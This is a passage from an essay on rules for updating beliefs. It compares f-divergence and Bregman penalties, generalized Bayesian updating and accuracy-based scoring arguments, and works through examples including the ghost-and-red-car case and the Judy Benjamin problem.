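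Bissiri and Walker don't assume that f is smooth. They also show that f must be infinitely steep at zero, which excludes every power-family member with positive η. Under half chi-square, for example, suppose someone gives means of 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each. A single reading of −1.5 makes them certain that the mean is 0, and no later reading can change their mind. A reading of 2.5 makes them equally certain that it is 1. Processing both readings together leaves them at 1/2, but processing them one at a time leaves them certain of whichever mean the first reading favoured.

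In *Coherent Information Deletion*, Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) remove a data item from a posterior by reversing the sign of the loss. They prove that if removing two items separately must give the same result as removing them together, the only suitable f-divergence is again the logarithmic one. If we start from the joint half chi-square answer of 0.750, removing the readings one at a time gives 0.543, while removing both at once gives 0.563. With the logarithmic penalty, both methods return the answer to 0.5.

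The 2012 theorem assumes that the objective is an expected loss plus an f-divergence, that the losses of separate items add, and that processing the data together or in parts gives the same result for every prior and every loss that has a minimum. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) relaxes the second assumption by considering losses that add only if we compute each new loss from the beliefs reached so far.

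The restriction to f-divergences matters most, because Bregman divergences pass the test. At the minimum of a Bregman penalty, the slope of φ at p equals its slope at q minus the loss, apart from a constant that all hypotheses share. Losses add, so these changes in slope add too. Squared Euclidean distance gives 0.625 after one reading and 0.750 after two, whether the two are processed together or one at a time, and this agreement lasts until some probability reaches zero. This is the counterpart of Csiszár's result that transitivity leads to Bregman divergences. So the two-part test cannot reject squared distance without either the conditioning tests or the requirement that irrelevant splits make no difference.

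When there is a likelihood, the rival f-divergences can also give the same answer however we divide the data. If we condition on the readings, as in the earlier coin example, every strictly convex f-divergence gives 0.731. Chi-square gives two answers only because we entered the data as a loss. The counterexample shows that chi-square is a poor penalty in this objective, but not that using it always conflicts with Bayes's theorem.

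### Agreement without Bayes

Losses are most useful when there is no likelihood. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013; journal version 2016) considers someone who wants to know the median of a population but has no model of how the data arise. This person can use the distance |θ − x| between a candidate median θ and an observation x as the loss L, and multiply the prior by e^(−L). A loss can also express information that isn't a measurement, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero. In that case the loss can be wθ², where w is a positive weight.

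Choosing w is a serious difficulty. Measuring the loss in different units changes the posterior, and the two-part test can't determine w because the two routes agree for every value of it. In the example with two readings, halving the loss gives 0.622 by both routes, and doubling it gives 0.881. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways of setting w, such as matching the posterior's spread to the confidence intervals of ordinary statistics. When the loss is minus the log-likelihood, they take w = 1, which gives Bayes's theorem. This choice comes from the meaning of a likelihood, not from agreement across parts.

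Cripps shows how much freedom remains. He considers rules that turn a prior and the probabilities of a signal under each hypothesis into a posterior, without assuming that anyone minimises anything. He imposes four axioms:

1. An uninformative signal leaves beliefs unchanged.
2. The names of the signals make no difference.
3. Updating in parts gives the same result as updating at once. He calls this divisibility.
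4. From some starting point, suitable evidence can lead to any belief, and different evidence leads to different beliefs.

A rule satisfies all four exactly when it converts the prior into a "shadow prior" by some one-to-one function F, applies Bayes's theorem to the shadow prior, and converts the result back by the inverse of F. Bayes's rule is the case where F changes nothing.

Some other choices of F are strange. If F swaps the probabilities of two hypotheses, each gets the other's likelihood. Two readings of 0 then lower the probability that the mean is 0 from 0.5 to 0.269, whether we process them together or in parts. A more familiar choice is to raise probabilities to a power a and rescale. The rule then raises each likelihood to the power 1/a, which has the same effect as giving the loss a weight w = 1/a.

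When the loss is minus the log-likelihood, a Bregman penalty gives Cripps's rule with F(p) proportional to e raised to the slope of φ at p, as long as no probability reaches zero. Taking φ = a Σ p log p gives the power rule. Taking φ = −b Σ log p gives what Cripps calls exponential weighting, in which F(p) is proportional to e^(−b/p). At b = 1/2, two readings of 0 give 0.707 by both routes. Someone who insists on divisibility can therefore still choose among many penalties.

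To single out Bayes's rule when there are more than two hypotheses, Cripps adds three conditions. The rule must be continuous, it must preserve certainty, and the prior must be some weighted average of the possible posteriors. The last condition holds whenever the average posterior, weighted by the probability of each signal, equals the prior. Squaring the likelihood breaks this equality. In the earlier example of a coin that is either fair or has an 80% chance of heads, with even prior odds, squaring moves the probability of "fair" to 0.281 after heads and 0.862 after tails. Heads has probability 0.65, so the average is 0.484. Someone using this rule can predict before the toss that their probability of "fair" will fall on average from 0.5. That is a good reason to reject the rule, but it is separate from whether processing data together or in parts gives different results.

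### Is robustness worth the disagreement?

Knoblauch and colleagues make the best-known case for accepting the disagreement. They argue that Bayes's theorem assumes a prior worth using, a correct model of the data and unlimited computing power, and that modern applications often have none of these. Their "Rule of Three" lets the user choose a loss, a divergence from the prior and a set of permitted posteriors, and each choice can relax one assumption. They accept that the resulting weights may not multiply. The published version, *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule* (2022), makes the same argument.

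To see how another divergence can affect updating from a bad prior, suppose someone assigns a probability of only 0.01 to a mean of 0 and then gets ten readings of 0.

| Penalty | Ten readings together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Half chi-square | 0.060 | 0.411 |
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Twice squared Hellinger | 0.854 | 0.689 |

Updating with the Hellinger penalty corrects a mistaken prior faster than Bayes's theorem does, while updating with chi-square corrects it more slowly. But if the prior of 0.01 was a sound judgement, using Hellinger discards good information. The divergence doesn't show whether the prior was sound, so the user needs some reason to distrust the prior before choosing Hellinger.

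The protection also depends on whether we process the data together or in parts. Splitting the loss into smaller and smaller pieces brings the result for every member of the power family closer to the logarithmic answer, because the members are all nearly the same for small changes. Processing the readings one at a time already removes most of Hellinger's advantage over 0.600.

A defender can reply that we should always return to the original prior and process all the data together. The formula of Knoblauch and colleagues does this by summing the losses of all the data, and it gives the same answer whatever the order. This policy is reasonable for a fixed data set, but it is harder to follow for a person whose prior already reflects years of forgotten evidence, since they have no original prior to return to. Cripps objects that such a rule gives the starting belief a special role merely because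 it came first.

The practical disadvantage is smaller when computing power is limited. If we replace each posterior with the best approximation from a manageable family, joint and sequential processing usually disagree even under the logarithmic penalty, because the approximation discards details that would have affected the next update. Knoblauch and colleagues apply their method to large models of this kind, Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes, and report better predictions. This is evidence that the method is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that its outputs are rational degrees of belief.

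McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, make this distinction precise. Multiplying the prior by e^(−L), where L is the loss, and normalizing gives a "belief posterior" only if L is minus the log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Otherwise the result is a "decision posterior", a set of weights for choosing among actions at random, and the "prior" is a default that need not express anyone's beliefs. On this view, someone may use a Hellinger penalty to make decisions without believing that it is the right way to revise beliefs.

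They also argue that coherence singles out the logarithmic penalty only when a problem divides into independent subproblems. When it doesn't, as with networks or global constraints, they say that other penalties may be warranted. Their argument has a gap, because they state that the logarithmic measure is the only f-divergence that adds up across independent parts, but the reversed relative entropy does too. Another part of their axiom, which requires the best joint answer to be a product, does exclude the reversed measure. Bissiri and Walker's theorem doesn't assume independent subproblems, so the two-part test still applies to a user who gives up independence, unless the losses of successive data items also fail to add.

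### A robust loss is a different remedy

Protection against outliers comes from the loss, not from the penalty for moving away from the prior, although people often recommend other divergences for this purpose. Suppose the prior odds are again even, ten readings are 0, and one, from a faulty connection, is 10. With minus the log-likelihood as the loss, the total loss on the ten good readings is 5 lower for a mean of 0 than for a mean of 1, but the loss on the bad reading is 9.5 lower for a mean of 1. The logarithmic penalty then gives a mean of 0 a probability of only 0.011.

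Changing the penalty to Hellinger raises the probability that the mean is 0 to 0.056. No f-divergence can raise it above 1/2, because when two hypotheses start out equally probable, the one with the smaller total loss always ends up at least as probable as the other. Changing the loss raises it much more. If we use half the absolute error, each reading of 0 still favours a mean of 0 by 0.5, but the outlier now favours a mean of 1 by only 0.5. With the logarithmic penalty, the probability that the mean is 0 then becomes 0.989, and the order of the readings makes no difference.

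A divergence can supply such a loss by measuring how far a model's predictions are from the distribution of the data. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) uses this approach to extend the framework of Bissiri and colleagues, who had considered only the logarithmic score for fitting a model. Its alternative divergences compare models with data, so they don't replace the logarithmic measure for comparing posterior with prior.

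Recent papers still use both remedies. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) presents the Rule of Three, but handles misspecified likelihoods with the special case that changes the loss and keeps the logarithmic penalty. *Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) keeps a general divergence, and gives misspecification and limited computing power as the reasons for going beyond Bayes's theorem. A misspecified likelihood is a reason to change the loss, but the penalty should be changed only if the prior is distrusted.

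Ordinary Bayesian updating is also already robust in one sense. *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference* shows that minimising a loss plus a divergence is equivalent to playing against an adversary who distorts the loss and incurs a penalty that depends on the prior. This holds for the logarithmic divergence as well as for its rivals. A user who wants a different divergence for robustness therefore has to say which distortions they fear and why the logarithmic divergence guards against the wrong ones.

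## Can accuracy decide between the logarithmic measure and squared distance?

Squared distance passes the two-part test but fails the conditioning tests. Its defenders usually start instead from the idea that beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible, and try to derive the rules of rational belief from that alone. If they succeed, their argument may show which divergence to minimise without relying on judgements about particular examples.

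In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an influential argument of this kind that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. We can measure their inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each number and the truth, which counts as 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, and adding the results. Their inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving 0.5 to each would have been more accurate in both cases, with an inaccuracy of 0.50.

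### How a score generates a divergence

A scoring rule gives a penalty S(i, p) to a forecast p when outcome i occurs. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier used to assess weather forecasts, is the sum of squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, and equals 1 − 2p_i + Σ p_j². The logarithmic score is −log p_i.

A score is strictly proper if anyone with probabilities q expects q to receive a lower penalty than any other forecast. In symbols, Σ q_i S(i, p) is smallest only at p = q. Both scores have this property. Lewis and Fallis (2016) point out in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that without it, a person could lower their expected inaccuracy by changing their beliefs when they had no new evidence.

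The extra penalty that someone with probabilities q expects from p, compared with q, is

Σ q_i [S(i, p) − S(i, q)].

The Brier score generates the divergence Σ (p − q)², the squared Euclidean distance, and the logarithmic score generates Σ q log(q/p), the reversed relative entropy.

Every strictly proper score produces a Bregman divergence in this way. Let φ(q) be −Σ q_i S(i, q). For fixed p, −Σ q_i S(i, p) is a linear function of q that touches φ at q = p and lies below it everywhere else, so it is the tangent to φ at p. The extra penalty is the gap between φ and this tangent at q. Lukits traces the general theorem to John McCarthy in 1956.

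### A replacement for Jeffrey conditioning

In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) measure inaccuracy by squared distance, arguing that any other measure leads people into certain dilemmas. Their updating rule is to adopt, from the probabilities that the evidence permits, those with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with the old probabilities.

They treat certain and uncertain evidence differently. If the evidence rules out some possibilities, they drop those from the sum. The prior weights that remain are proportional to the conditional probabilities, so strict propriety makes ordinary conditioning the best response. If the evidence only changes the total probabilities of a partition's cells, they keep every possibility in the sum. The expected penalty is then a constant plus the squared distance from the prior, so minimizing it gives the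 squared-distance update, which adds the same amount to every outcome in a cell without letting any probability fall below zero.

In their example, someone in the distance is Paul, Jeff or Taj, with prior probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Paul and Jeff are men and Taj is a woman. A glimpse lowers the probability of a man from 5/6 to 1/2. Jeffrey conditioning gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), while their rule gives (0.167, 0.333, 0.5). By the old probabilities, the expected Brier penalties are 0.780 and 0.778. (They print the second as 35/54, or 0.648, but it should be 7/9. Their rule still comes out ahead.)

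Leitgeb and Pettigrew consider it a virtue that their rule can raise a probability from zero, which Jeffrey conditioning can't do. They also accept that their rule doesn't approach ordinary conditioning as the evidence approaches certainty, because even strong evidence leaves every possibility open if it isn't certain.

### Ghosts and elections

Levinstein targets that gap between near certainty and certainty in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating* (2012). Suppose you are about 95% sure that the car behind a door is blue and not red. You also think there is a 0.0005 probability that ghosts exist, and that this has nothing to do with the car. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red.

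| | Blue, ghosts | Blue, no ghosts | Red, ghosts | Red, no ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.000476 | 0.95 | 0.000025 | 0.0495 |
| Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule | 0 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.520 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | 0.000005 | 0.009995 | 0.000495 | 0.989505 |

Seeing a red car makes you 47% sure that there are ghosts, because the rule adds the same 0.47 to the probability of a red car with ghosts and the probability of a red car without ghosts. As the probability that the car is red rises towards 1, the probability of ghosts rises towards 0.475. If you become certain that the car is red, the probability of ghosts drops back to 0.0005.

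In his other example, the president has a 43% chance of re-election, but only 25% if unemployment rises. You become 98% sure that unemployment will rise. The rule then raises the probability of re-election to 44%, whereas Jeffrey conditioning lowers it to about 25%.

Levinstein concludes that we should reject the Brier score as a measure of inaccuracy. He shows that the logarithmic score leads to Jeffrey conditioning instead.

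Leitgeb and Pettigrew had already replied that someone whose evidence leaves the probabilities within each cell in their old ratios can add this as a further constraint, which permits only the Jeffrey posterior. Levinstein calls this ad hoc, since such structure should follow from the pursuit of accuracy. The constraint may describe the evidence fairly, because the open door shows only the car's colour. But once we impose it, only one posterior remains, so the accuracy rule plays no part in selecting it.

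### Is the score at fault, or the recipe?

Both sides in this exchange evaluate posteriors with the old probabilities, which the evidence has made out of date. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace avoided this in 2006 by asking, before any evidence arrives, which plan for responding to it has the lowest expected penalty. They showed that under any strictly proper score, including Brier's, the best plan is to condition. Lewis and Fallis explain that the posterior planned for evidence E affects the penalty only in cases where E arrives, and in those cases the prior weights of the outcomes are proportional to their probabilities given E.

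We can treat the glimpse in the same way, supposing that it has probability 0.15 if the person is Paul or Jeff and 0.75 if it is Taj. Its joint probabilities with the three are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125, so conditioning on it gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the Jeffrey posterior. In the cases where the glimpse occurs, this posterior has a lower expected Brier penalty than Leitgeb and Pettigrew's by 0.0022. Theirs had the lower expected penalty by exactly the same margin when we used the old probabilities. The exact figures for the glimpse don't matter. We need only judge that it is five times as likely for a woman as for a man and doesn't favour one man over the other, and Jeffrey conditioning already depends on such a judgement.

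So the bad updates are evidence against the recipe, but not against the Brier score as a measure of accuracy. Levinstein anticipates this defence and admits that using an outdated prior looks odd. He responds with an example in which Alice, who has the prior about the car and ghosts, compares two other people. Leopold has the beliefs in the second row of the table, and the other person has those in the third. By the Brier score, Alice expects Leopold to be more accurate, with a penalty of about 1.42 compared with 1.86 for the other person. Yet if she used Jeffrey conditioning after seeing the car, she would adopt the other person's beliefs.

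This is consistent. Before the door opens, Alice thinks the car is almost certainly blue and both people are badly wrong. Which of them is less wrong is a different question from what she should believe after seeing a red car.

Pettigrew's attempt to rescue the recipe gives a further reason to distrust it. In *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, Pettigrew (2020) conceded that the recipe doesn't produce conditioning with the Brier score when we express evidence learned with certainty as a constraint. The logarithmic score does, but it can't support Joyce's argument, because someone who gives probability 1 to rain and 1 to no rain gets a penalty of −log 1 = 0 whatever happens. His "enhanced log score" therefore gives a penalty of −log x + x for probability x in a truth and x for probability x in a falsehood. If the probabilities total 1, the penalty is the ordinary logarithmic one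 plus 1, so the updates are the same. He proved that, apart from rescaling, this is the only strictly proper score with one term per outcome for which the recipe gives conditioning.

A week later he withdrew his support in *Update on updating* (2020). Catrin Campbell-Moore had asked what happens if the score covers every proposition, including combinations such as "Jeff or Taj". Suppose we rule out Taj. The propositions "Jeff" and "Jeff or Taj" had prior probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3, and they must now have the same probability. Under every strictly proper score that adds one term per proposition, the best choice is the average, 7/12, whereas conditioning gives 3/5. With three outcomes, the recipe therefore gives the squared-distance answer for all these scores, not the Bayesian one. In a comment, Leszek Wroński asked whether this contradicts the proof that the logarithmic score gives conditioning.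 It doesn't, because the score in that proof covers only the individual outcomes. But Levinstein's contrast between the two scores does depend on leaving the combinations out.

### Symmetry or locality?

Alice's preference for Leopold shows that the Brier score depends on how someone spreads probability over the false possibilities. Suppose the car is blue and there are no ghosts. Leopold and the other person both gave this a probability of about 0.01, but Leopold's penalty is 1.47 and the other person's is 1.96. Leopold does better because he divided the remaining probability almost evenly between two falsehoods instead of putting it all on one. Whether accuracy should depend on that spread is a question about the scores themselves, and each score has a uniqueness theorem in its favour.

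Among strictly proper scores that treat all outcomes alike, only the Brier score and its rescaled versions generate a symmetric divergence. Lukits traces this result to Leonard Savage's 1971 work. The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that fairness requires symmetry. If one of two theories is right and we don't know which, we should count the wrong one as equally far from the truth in either case. Pettigrew argued in 2016 that we think of inaccuracy as a distance between a person's beliefs and the ideal ones, but have no intuition about the direction in which to measure it. He added that we would expect to have such an intuition if the direction mattered.

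Pettigrew's argument is weak, since people may never have considered the question. Against Selten, Lukits replies that a score should distinguish between theories when one makes a much stronger claim. For example, one theory gives a coin a 50% chance of heads and another gives it 99%. If the coin is fair, the 99% theory has an expected extra logarithmic penalty of 1.61, but if the chance of heads is 99%, the 50% theory's is only 0.64. The expected extra Brier penalty is 0.48 in both cases. It seems reasonable to treat unfounded confidence as the worse mistake, though the idea of closeness to the truth doesn't require it.

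Selten also objected that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to tiny probabilities, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurs. McCutcheon (2019), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, replies that such a person deserves the penalty, and that milder errors raise the average penalty only slightly. For example, if a coin has a one in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge, assigning this a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty.

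The logarithmic score is the only strictly proper local score, where "local" means that the penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened. Suppose the penalty is f(p_i), with f differentiable. Strict propriety requires Σ q_i f(p_i) to be smallest at p = q among forecasts that total 1, so q_i f′(q_i) must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, x f′(x) is therefore constant, so f(x) is −c log x plus a constant. McCutcheon credits this theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and proves it for any strictly decreasing f, without assuming differentiability.

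His best argument for locality uses a coin and a die. If the coin lands tails, someone rolls the die. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of a six and Beatrice thinks 1/2. For heads, tails with a six, and tails without one, their forecasts are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy counts as less accurate because of her opinion about the die.

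Lukits gives a sharper example, in which someone draws a coloured token from a bag. Tatum's forecast for the three possible colours is (0.12, 0.86, 0.02) and Casey's is (0.10, 0.54, 0.36). The token drawn is the first colour.

| | Tatum | Casey |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the truth | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brier penalty | 1.514 | 1.231 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 2.120 | 2.303 |

Tatum gave the true outcome a higher probability but gets a larger Brier penalty, mostly for putting 0.86 on the second colour. Lukits finds this counterintuitive but not decisive, because we may want to credit a forecaster for being unsure about the outcomes that didn't happen.

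Betting can be used to defend either measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes Levinstein's proposal, which builds on Mark Schervish's work, to judge a probability by the decisions it leads to, averaged over the decisions one might face. Suppose someone offers Tatum and Casey a ticket on each colour at a random price between £0 and £1. A ticket pays £1 if its colour comes up, and they buy it whenever the price is below their probability for that colour. Compared with someone who knew the colour, a person who assigns probability x to a false colour loses x²/2 on average, and one who assigns x to the true colour loses (1 − x)²/2. The total is half the Brier penalty, so Tatum loses about 14p more than Casey. But suppose they instead each divide the same stake among the colours in proportion to their probabilities,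 at the same odds. Only the money on the true colour pays, and Tatum ends up with 20% more than Casey. Both are sensible ways to bet, and the aim of being close to the truth doesn't favour one over the other.

Lewis and Fallis make a related objection to the Brier score. Tom committed a murder, and a detective gives Tom, Dick and Harry probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Evidence then shows only that Harry is innocent, so the detective moves to 1/4, 3/4 and 0. This seems like an improvement, but the Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.13, while the logarithmic penalty falls from 1.95 to 1.39. Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier score can't be used to justify conditioning. That conclusion is too strong, because Greaves and Wallace's result needs only strict propriety, which the Brier score has. The best policy can still increase the penalty in an unlucky case, as it does here by raising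 the probability that Dick, who is innocent, is the murderer.

They also say, incorrectly, that a logarithmic score is immune to such cases if we add up the penalties for every true proposition. If the detective starts at 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13, clearing Harry raises that total from 3.80 to 3.89, because the probability of the true proposition "Tom or Harry did it" falls from 7/13 to 1/7. The advantage of the logarithmic score in elimination cases therefore also depends on scoring only the individual outcomes.

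Pettigrew had a separate reason for wanting a single score. If several are acceptable, a change of belief that reduces inaccuracy on one can increase it on another. Lukits answers that a reason for wanting a single score is not evidence about which score to choose. Pettigrew's 2016 case for the Brier score also used an axiom that ties accuracy to calibration, the match between probabilities and the proportion of propositions that turn out true. Levinstein objected in *Accuracy uncomposed* that an accuracy theory should explain the value of calibration, not assume it.

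The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now says that the 2010 argument gave no reason to prefer Euclidean distance to alternatives such as the sum of absolute differences. It also describes a newer calibration test, by Williams and Pettigrew, which allows every continuous, strictly proper score that adds one term per proposition. This test does not decide between Brier's score and the enhanced logarithmic one.

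### Which direction does the logarithmic score support?

Even if the logarithmic score is the right one, the recipe does not lead to the logarithmic relative entropy. Someone with prior q expects a posterior p to receive the penalty

−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p, so minimising the expected penalty means minimising the reversed relative entropy. Levinstein's derivation of Jeffrey conditioning does this, as does the enhanced log score, and Wroński points out the equivalence in his comment. The reversal is easy to miss because both directions of relative entropy give the same answer for a single partition.

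The logarithmic measure and the reversed measure give different posteriors when the constraint fixes a mean. In the earlier example with values 1, 2 and 3 and a required mean of 2.2, the expected logarithmic penalty under the prior is 1.210 for the reversed measure's posterior and 1.217 for the logarithmic measure's. Someone who follows the recipe should therefore reject the logarithmic update.

The standard direction, Σ p log(p/q), is the extra penalty that someone who already holds the posterior expects the prior to receive. Minimising it means choosing the new beliefs by which the old ones look least inaccurate. This is an odd way to seek the truth, though it may be good for keeping belief changes conservative.

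A different accuracy argument does support the standard direction. Suppose we accept only that the correct distribution has mean 2.2, and we want the largest guaranteed improvement over the prior's expected logarithmic penalty. For the logarithmic posterior, log(p/q) is a linear function of the value, so the improvement is the same under every distribution with mean 2.2: about 0.191, which equals the logarithmic relative entropy. No other forecast can guarantee as much, because strict propriety means that every other forecast does worse if the logarithmic posterior is correct. The reversed posterior guarantees only 0.062.

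The same reasoning works for the Brier score and selects squared distance. So this argument can settle the direction of the measure only after we choose a score. The argument also uses the worst case instead of expectations under the prior. The reversed posterior does worst if the correct distribution is (0, 0.8, 0.2), which rules out the value that was most likely under the prior. Someone who trusts their prior has little reason to guard against that case.

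## Does the logarithmic measure fail tests of its own?

The best-known counterexample to the logarithmic measure comes from van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), which extends the story of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy, a soldier, is in a swamp with her patrol during war games. The area has a Red half and a Blue half, each containing a Second Company area and a Headquarters area. Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. An officer then radios that he can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company area. Contact breaks off. How probable should Judy now think it is that she is in Blue?

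The message fixes the odds inside Red but not Red's total, which we can call r. The posterior is therefore 3r/4 for Red's Second Company area, r/4 for its Headquarters area and 1 − r for Blue. For the power family,

Σ p^(η+1) q^(−η) = 2^η [S r^(η+1) + (1 − r)^(η+1)],

where S = 2^η [(3/4)^(η+1) + (1/4)^(η+1)]. Setting the rate of change with r to zero gives (1 − r)/r = S^(1/η). Red and Blue started level, and these are the new odds on Blue.

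At η = 1, S is 1.25, so the odds are 1.25 to 1. At η = −1/2, S is 0.966 and the odds are 0.966^(−2), or 1.072 to 1. As η approaches 0, the odds approach 1.140 to 1, where 1.140 is e raised to the logarithmic relative entropy inside Red (¾ log(3/2) + ¼ log(1/2) = 0.131). As η approaches −1, S approaches 1 and the odds approach even.

| Measure | Red, Second Company | Red, Headquarters | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
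| Chi-square | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.533 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.517 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

The logarithm of S^(1/η) is the Rényi divergence, at α = η + 1, between the new and old shares inside Red. It is positive whenever α is positive and the shares have changed, so every member of the family with η above −1 makes Blue more probable. Members with η below −1 make it less probable. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) derive the same four results in *Learning From Conditionals* and describe the f-divergences that favour Red as mathematically quite complex. But one of them is just chi-square with prior and posterior exchanged, Σ (p − q)²/p, which gives Blue a probability of 0.464.

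Among all smooth f-divergences, not just those in the power family, only the reversed measure leaves the probability of Blue unchanged whatever odds the officer gives. This condition requires x f′(x) to be a straight-line function of x, so f must be −log x, up to a scale factor and a linear term. The strong independence requirement, which gives the answer of 1/9 in the kangaroo problem, forces f to be x log x. No smooth f-divergence can therefore meet both requirements.

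### Should Blue stay at one half?

Many people expect Blue to stay at 1/2, because the officer told Judy only what to think if she is in Red and said he didn't know where she was. It is also odd that the logarithmic measure raises Blue's probability whichever Red area the officer favours. Odds of 3 to 1 on Headquarters would give the same 0.533.

Van Fraassen and two co-authors defended changing the probability of Blue in 1986, as Eva and colleagues report, by considering a stronger message. Suppose the officer says that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly in the Second Company area. This seems to rule out only one of four equally likely areas, so ordinary conditioning raises the probability of Blue to 2/3. If certainty raises it that far, it is hard to see why odds of 3 to 1 shouldn't raise it by a smaller amount. Under the logarithmic measure, the probability rises smoothly with the odds,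 to 0.591 at 9 to 1 and 0.654 at 99 to 1.

The reversed measure keeps the probability of Blue at 0.5 even at odds of a million to one. If the officer instead says that Judy has a one in two million chance of being in Red's Headquarters area, the reversed measure follows Jeffrey conditioning and moves Blue to 2/3. Yet that area ends up with almost the same tiny probability after either message. Levinstein criticized Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule for a similar gap between near certainty and certainty. Eva and colleagues, who cite his criticism with approval, reply that only a message of certainty rules out a way of being in Red. They are right, but odds of a million to one very nearly rule one out.

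I think the disagreement has more to do with how the officer came to send the message than with which divergence is right. He could have sent the same words for any of these reasons:

- He knows that patrols dropped over Red land in the Second Company area three times out of four, and this has no bearing on whether Judy's patrol was over Red. Conditioning on his message leaves Blue at 0.5.
- Sensors in Red's Headquarters area detect two thirds of landings there, and they have stayed silent. The probability of that area falls from 1/4 to 1/12 before rescaling, and Blue ends at 0.6.
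- A lookout in Red's Second Company area has heard a noise that is three times as likely if the patrol is there as if it is anywhere else. Blue ends at 0.333.

All three give odds of 3 to 1 inside Red. The answers from conditioning differ much more than those from the four measures, so Judy would gain more from learning the officer's reason than from choosing the best divergence. The reason also matters when the message is certain. If the officer knows that every patrol dropped over Red lands in the Second Company area, Blue should stay at 0.5, because Judy has learned a fact about Red, not that a search of one area found nobody.

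If Judy has no idea of the reason, she needs a default. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (Vasudevan 2020) tries to make sense of Red's lower probability. According to Eva and colleagues, its premise is that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant. Repeated trials suggest another way to make sense of the lower probability. If we drop a thousand patrols at random and find that exactly three quarters of those in Red are in the Second Company area, we should expect about 53.3% of all the patrols to be in Blue. A lopsided split is more likely among fewer patrols, so it is evidence that fewer landed in Red. This reasoning is correct for the thousand patrols, but Judy has no such count, only a message about one patrol.

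### The case for the reversed measure

Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a solution that keeps Blue at 1/2. Eva and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to minimising the reversed relative entropy, although Douven and Romeijn don't recommend that measure in every case. They think the right measure depends on how firmly a person holds each belief, and they sometimes use the Hellinger measure. Wroński (2018), in *In Good Form*, goes further and argues for the reversed measure on several grounds. He also considers a version in which Judy learns the odds inside both territories. If the odds are 3 to 1 in Red and 9 to 1 in Blue, the logarithmic measure raises Red to 0.559, because the more surprising odds are now in Blue. The reversed measure again keeps both territories at 1/2.

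Eva and colleagues don't base their argument on Judy's case, because people disagree about it. They start from Jeffrey conditioning, which they take to require an f-divergence, and add that a person should minimise the expected inaccuracy of their new beliefs, as measured by some strictly proper score. Only the reversed measure meets both requirements. But the same method led to the problems with ghosts and red cars, and someone who rejects it has no reason to accept its answer for Judy.

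They also prove that if Judy adds "Red stays at 1/2" as a second constraint, every f-divergence gives the bottom row of the table. A defender of the logarithmic measure can therefore reach 1/2 whenever the officer's words justify that constraint. A defender of the Hellinger measure did the same in the kangaroo problem, by stating independence as a constraint. With any measure, we have to state some of our background knowledge explicitly, and the measures differ in which parts we can leave out.

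Eva and colleagues accept that the reversed measure isn't enough by itself. In one of their examples, a scientist called Lena learns that she had miscalculated and that hypothesis H makes an experimental result E very likely. H should then become more probable if she already gives E a probability above 1/2, and less probable if she gives it one below 1/2. The reversed measure leaves the probability of H unchanged in both cases, so they say Lena should first add this requirement as a constraint.

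This repair doesn't work as written. The reversed measure is smallest when H keeps its old probability, which the added constraint rules out. For any permitted increase, a smaller permitted increase is closer to the old distribution, so there is no nearest one. Lena can work out how much H's probability should rise by applying Bayes's theorem to the evidence that made her expect E, without using a divergence.

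### News that can only point one way

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a more general objection. Take the three-sided die again, with a prior of 1/3 for each face, and suppose someone is about to learn its expected score, m. From this prior, the logarithmic update gives a two the probability

(√(4 − 3(m − 2)²) − 1)/3.

The updated probability of a two is 1/3 if m is 2 and less than 1/3 otherwise. At m = 2.5, it is 0.268. Suppose this person also has higher-order probabilities for the possible values of m. Their present probability of a two, 1/3, should equal the average of the probabilities they might move to. Since none of those is above 1/3, the average can equal 1/3 only if the person is certain that m is 2, and therefore certain that the news won't change their probabilities.

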